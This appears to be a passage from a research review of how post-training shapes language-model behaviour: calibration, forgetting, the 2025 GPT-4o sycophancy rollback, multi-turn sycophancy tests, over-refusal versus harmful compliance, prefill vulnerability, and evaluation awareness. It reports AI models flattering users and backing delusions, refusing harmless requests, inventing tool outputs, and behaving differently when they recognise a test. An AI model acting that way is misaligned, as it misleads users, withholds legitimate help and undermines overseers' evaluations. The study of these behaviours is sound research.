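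Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Classifiers using the models' activations separated the texts well, but the models' own answers were often close to chance, and some models tended to swap the two labels. With the same prompt, the post-trained version distinguished the texts less well than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons.

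However, a successful classifier doesn't prove that the model has worked out the answer. Laubrock found that counting words separated human and AI texts at least as well as reading activations did. The clues were in the text, so the classifier may have used ones that the model never uses.

Laubrock also added about 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as human or AI writing, to SFT data for the base version of OLMo 2 7B. This improved the model's judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where different features distinguish human from AI writing. The model had learned to use information it already represented, but applied it wrongly to a new kind of text.

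### Recovering calibrated confidence

Post-training makes a model's answer probabilities less well calibrated, but much of the lost calibration is recoverable. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a post-trained model answer a question, then used the average probability that its base model assigned to the answer's tokens as the confidence score.

Running two models is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper method. They fitted a linear map from the post-trained model's final activations to those of the base model, then used the base model's output layer to turn the result into probabilities. Neither method needs to know which answers are correct. These are the calibration errors on TriviaQA:

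| Post-trained model | Its own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

Once fitted, the map uses only activations from the post-trained model, so those activations must still contain most of the information needed for calibration. The map worked about as well on question sets that Tan and colleagues hadn't used to fit it.

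On TriviaQA, much of the problem seems to have been general overconfidence. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number, chosen using questions with known answers, worked as well as BaseCal or slightly better. On MMLU, the base model's probabilities had clearly lower Brier scores than the rescaled ones, so they seem to have added information about which answers were wrong.

The recovery was incomplete. On SQuAD, another question set, the calibration error stayed between 0.21 and 0.32 even with the base model's probabilities. BaseCal corrects a score that a developer calculates from the answer, so it doesn't make the assistant say "I'm not sure". Tan and colleagues didn't test it on long answers or complex reasoning.

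How post-training causes the overconfidence is still unclear. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which adjust a model's overall confidence without changing which token it ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they don't explain the overconfidence.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

The same gap between behaviour and representation appears when a model loses a behaviour. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own writing. But they could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and this ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

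The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If training keeps pushing the weights in one direction, the distance they move is proportional to the number of steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of that number. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make a consistent change take three times as many steps and a random drift nine times as many. The loss of the behaviour slowed as expected for a consistent change, while the loss of the representations slowed as expected for random drift.

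Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in a small model pretrained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its representations of French began to break down only after that. If they put French back into the training data before the breakdown, the model recovered French immediately. After the breakdown, it relearned French much less easily. They also tested formatting habits in two larger models that write code, but found the separation only in limited cases.

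These experiments removed part of what a model had learned without adding anything to compete with it. They didn't test refusal, sycophancy or reinforcement learning. Still, intact representations could explain why models relearn a behaviour faster than they first learned it.

Surviving representations could also explain how habits from pretraining persist in an assistant that no longer shows them. But Luo and colleagues' account doesn't include any tendency for a model to return to its old behaviour. In their experiments, the model kept the means to write French but wrote only English until French returned to its training data. A surviving representation makes a behaviour easier to restore, but restoring it still takes a prompt or further training.

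## Released assistants under pressure and in use

Most of the training experiments used small open models. The assistants that companies release have had much more training, and their users push back, seek praise and get upset over the course of long conversations. Tests of these assistants show which behaviours fail in practice, but rarely which stage of training caused the failure. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the base models behind their assistants secret, so outsiders can't compare the two.

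A refusal may not come from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a test of how often Fable refuses measures the safeguards as well as the model. Such safeguards also raise false alarms, which Anthropic is working to reduce while it keeps a deliberately wide safety margin against jailbreaks, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

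### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the new version praised almost any idea uncritically and, according to users, even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the problem, and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday.

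The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

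OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. The update did well on the other automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, much as the new reward did, and a model that flatters users would do well on both if people approve of flattery.

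OpenAI's remark about holding sycophancy in check might suggest that the tendency was already there and returned when the restraint weakened. The tilting formula can distinguish this from a push by the new reward, because under the formula weakening the restraint cannot raise the rate of flattery above its level before reinforcement learning. Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of its responses before reinforcement learning, and the main reward lowers the log-odds of flattery by 2 nats, which brings the rate down to 5.5%. Halving the main reward's effect raises the rate to 14%, and removing it restores the original 30%. If the main reward's effect is halved and a thumbs-up reward adds 2 nats, the rate rises to 54%.

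A rate of flattery above the starting level therefore requires something that favours flattery. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's rate before reinforcement learning, and that rate would also include whatever the model had picked up in SFT. Still, rewards that favoured flattery are a better explanation than the pretrained prior. OpenAI describes each GPT-4o update as new post-training, so the withdrawn version and its replacement probably had the same base model, and a shared prior can't explain why only one of them was so sycophantic.

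### Sycophancy over several turns

OpenAI's change to the system prompt helped before the company replaced the model. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt can help newer assistants. In each of its 500 scenarios, another model plays a user and sends five messages, adapting to each reply. In one, a user anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data.

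In 390 of the scenarios, the assistant fails if it gives unwarranted agreement, praise or help. The other 110 test warmth, and the assistant fails these if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared, or takes over a decision that belongs to the user. A judge model scores each conversation, and even a mild fault counts as a failure.

The researchers compared a baseline system prompt with one that told the assistant to put accuracy first. For four assistants, they also tried a balanced prompt, which had similar rules about standing firm but asked for proportionate warmth. In each cell of this table, the first figure is the rate of sycophancy failures and the second is the rate of warmth failures:

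| Assistant | Baseline prompt | Balanced prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% / 5.5% | 24.9% / 0.9% | 7.4% / 41.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% / 4.5% | – | 22.3% / 9.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% / 5.5% | 28.2% / 0.9% | 16.2% / 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% / 0.9% | – | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% / 1.8% | – | 7.3% / 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% / 5.5% | 18.7% / 1.8% | 7.4% / 10.0% |
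| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% / 0.9% | 8.2% / 0.0% | 3.1% / 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% / 26.4% | – | 0.8% / 40.0% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy the most, but every assistant also failed more often on warmth, and about half of those warmth failures were serious. The true increase in warmth failures may be larger, because they became more common when a stronger model played the user. The balanced prompt reduced sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of warmth. Across the four assistants, it cut the odds of a sycophancy failure by a factor of 3 to 5.5.

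However, Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt by hand against their own scoring rules. The judge also scored sycophancy in the 110 conversations that tested warmth, and the prompt reduced it much less there. Gemini's rate fell from 65.5% to 47.3%, DeepSeek's and GLM's fell by less than three percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's stayed at 14.5%. The prompt may work better when a user openly presses for agreement than when the user is in distress and mostly wants support.

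A prompt alone got these assistants to stand firm, so they evidently could, but they didn't do it often enough by default. This fits the evidence from inside models that post-training can leave an ability in place but unexpressed, though it doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training set the default.

In 94% of the sycophancy failures that the researchers could locate, the clearest example came after the assistant's first reply, and in nearly a third it came in the fifth and last reply. The most common fault was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure alone, which happened in a third of the sycophancy conversations with the baseline prompt. No assistant refused to change its mind when the user brought good evidence.

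Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends (57%) and least common in those about science and technology (30%). Assistants may do better where they can check a claim, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison of maths with medicine.

The rates in the table are higher than we should expect in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each planned scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. Most failures were mild. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed seriously in 31% of the sycophancy conversations, and GPT-6 Astra in 5%.

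One transcript of an assistant standing firm is also weak evidence that it will do so again. When the researchers ran 100 of the sycophancy scenarios three times with three of the assistants, only 49–62% of the scenarios got the same verdict every time, although the overall rates moved by no more than five points. The verdicts vary because an assistant often has a middling chance of giving in.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

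Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured two kinds of mistake in 21 open instruct models. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and harmful compliance is producing unsafe content in response to a harmful one. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03), so knowing how often a model over-refuses says almost nothing about how often it complies with harmful requests. Here are five of the models on OR-Bench, a test that includes many harmless requests that look dangerous:

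| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, strongly affects the correlation because it made many mistakes of both kinds. Across 18 of the other 20 models, the published rates have a correlation of about −0.4. With so few models, that could be chance, but there may well be a moderate trade-off that including Airavata obscures. Qwen2.5 32B made almost no mistakes of either kind, so any such trade-off can be avoided.

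Refusal rates were fairly stable within a model family, which Al Hasan and Biswas take as a sign that post-training matters more than architecture. But models in a family usually share much of their pretraining data as well, so the prior could also explain the stability. The two 32-billion-parameter models in the table make a better comparison because they share the same prior. DeepSeek built its model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B base model on reasoning examples, so the difference in harmful compliance must come from what each company did after pretraining.

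The figures for harmful compliance are less certain than those for over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99 but whose harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A human check doesn't settle which judge to trust, because its reported results contradict each other. A reviewer looked at 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and reportedly sided with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41.

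The differences between successive versions of Claude look more like a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. Without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. Both results could come from moving a single threshold for how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, as Qwen2.5 seems to do, a model must get better at distinguishing malicious requests from legitimate ones.

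How reliably a model keeps refusing over a long conversation depends on the subject. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns.

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training acted mostly on the first few words of a response. This left models vulnerable to prefills, where someone else writes the start of the response. The vulnerability remains, and Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to it than Sonnet 4.6. That doesn't show whether safety training still acts mostly on the first few words, because a prefill could also work by making the model treat the supplied words as its own and stay consistent with them.

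### Honesty in recent assistants

Anthropic also reported that hallucination and sycophancy had decreased markedly from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but it mentioned discouraging, "wet blanket" responses as a caveat. Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy prompt caused a related problem, so a lower sycophancy score may partly reflect a more discouraging assistant.

Recent models seem to be getting better at noticing when they lack the context or tools a request needs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.8% for handling missing context honestly, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier model. For requests that needed a tool the model didn't have, the score rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. Earlier models often invented the tool's output, but Mythos Preview told the user that it lacked the tool. The score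 for honesty about false premises rose less, from 76% to 80%.

Models can handle gaps in their own knowledge differently from gaps in the prompt. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, but only 15th for declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Thakur and colleagues found the same difference in their Minecraft test.

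There is much less evidence about calibration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 "is poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". In an exercise with biology experts, the model tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work. This is a fault of scientific judgement, so it is weak evidence about calibration on questions with known answers.

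Another weakness of developers' tests is that models increasingly recognise them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema notes, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed behaviour, so we can't correct the scores for it.

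### Which behaviour is the most fragile?

Disagreeing with users has the clearest record of failing under pressure. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, simulated users got models to stop disagreeing just by persisting. Refusal looks stronger on plain requests, since several of the 21 open models gave no harmful answers on OR-Bench, but jailbreaks and prefills can still defeat it.

Assistants often fail to admit ignorance even before a user applies pressure. If an assistant already guesses at 90% of the questions it can't answer, an insistent user can raise that rate by only ten percentage points, and such a small change would make its willingness to admit ignorance look more resistant to pressure than it is. Hardly any studies have measured whether an assistant's confidence stays calibrated when a user pushes for a firmer answer.

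These results don't support a full ranking. Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult conversations and counted mild faults, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content in single responses to fixed prompts. A failure rate of 27% in the first test and 16% in the second therefore can't show which behaviour is weaker. The tests also apply different kinds of pressure, and nobody knows how many rounds of pleading are equivalent to one prefill.

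A fair comparison would apply the same pressure to all four behaviours. A simulated user could insist five times on a harmful request, on a false claim, on an answer to a question the assistant can't answer, and on more certainty than the evidence allows. Researchers would then measure how much the log-odds of the right behaviour fell between the first reply and the fifth, and subtract the change in a conversation where the user only made neutral remarks. A developer with access to the base model could run the same test on it to find out whether the behaviours that pretraining made unlikely were the ones that weakened under pressure.
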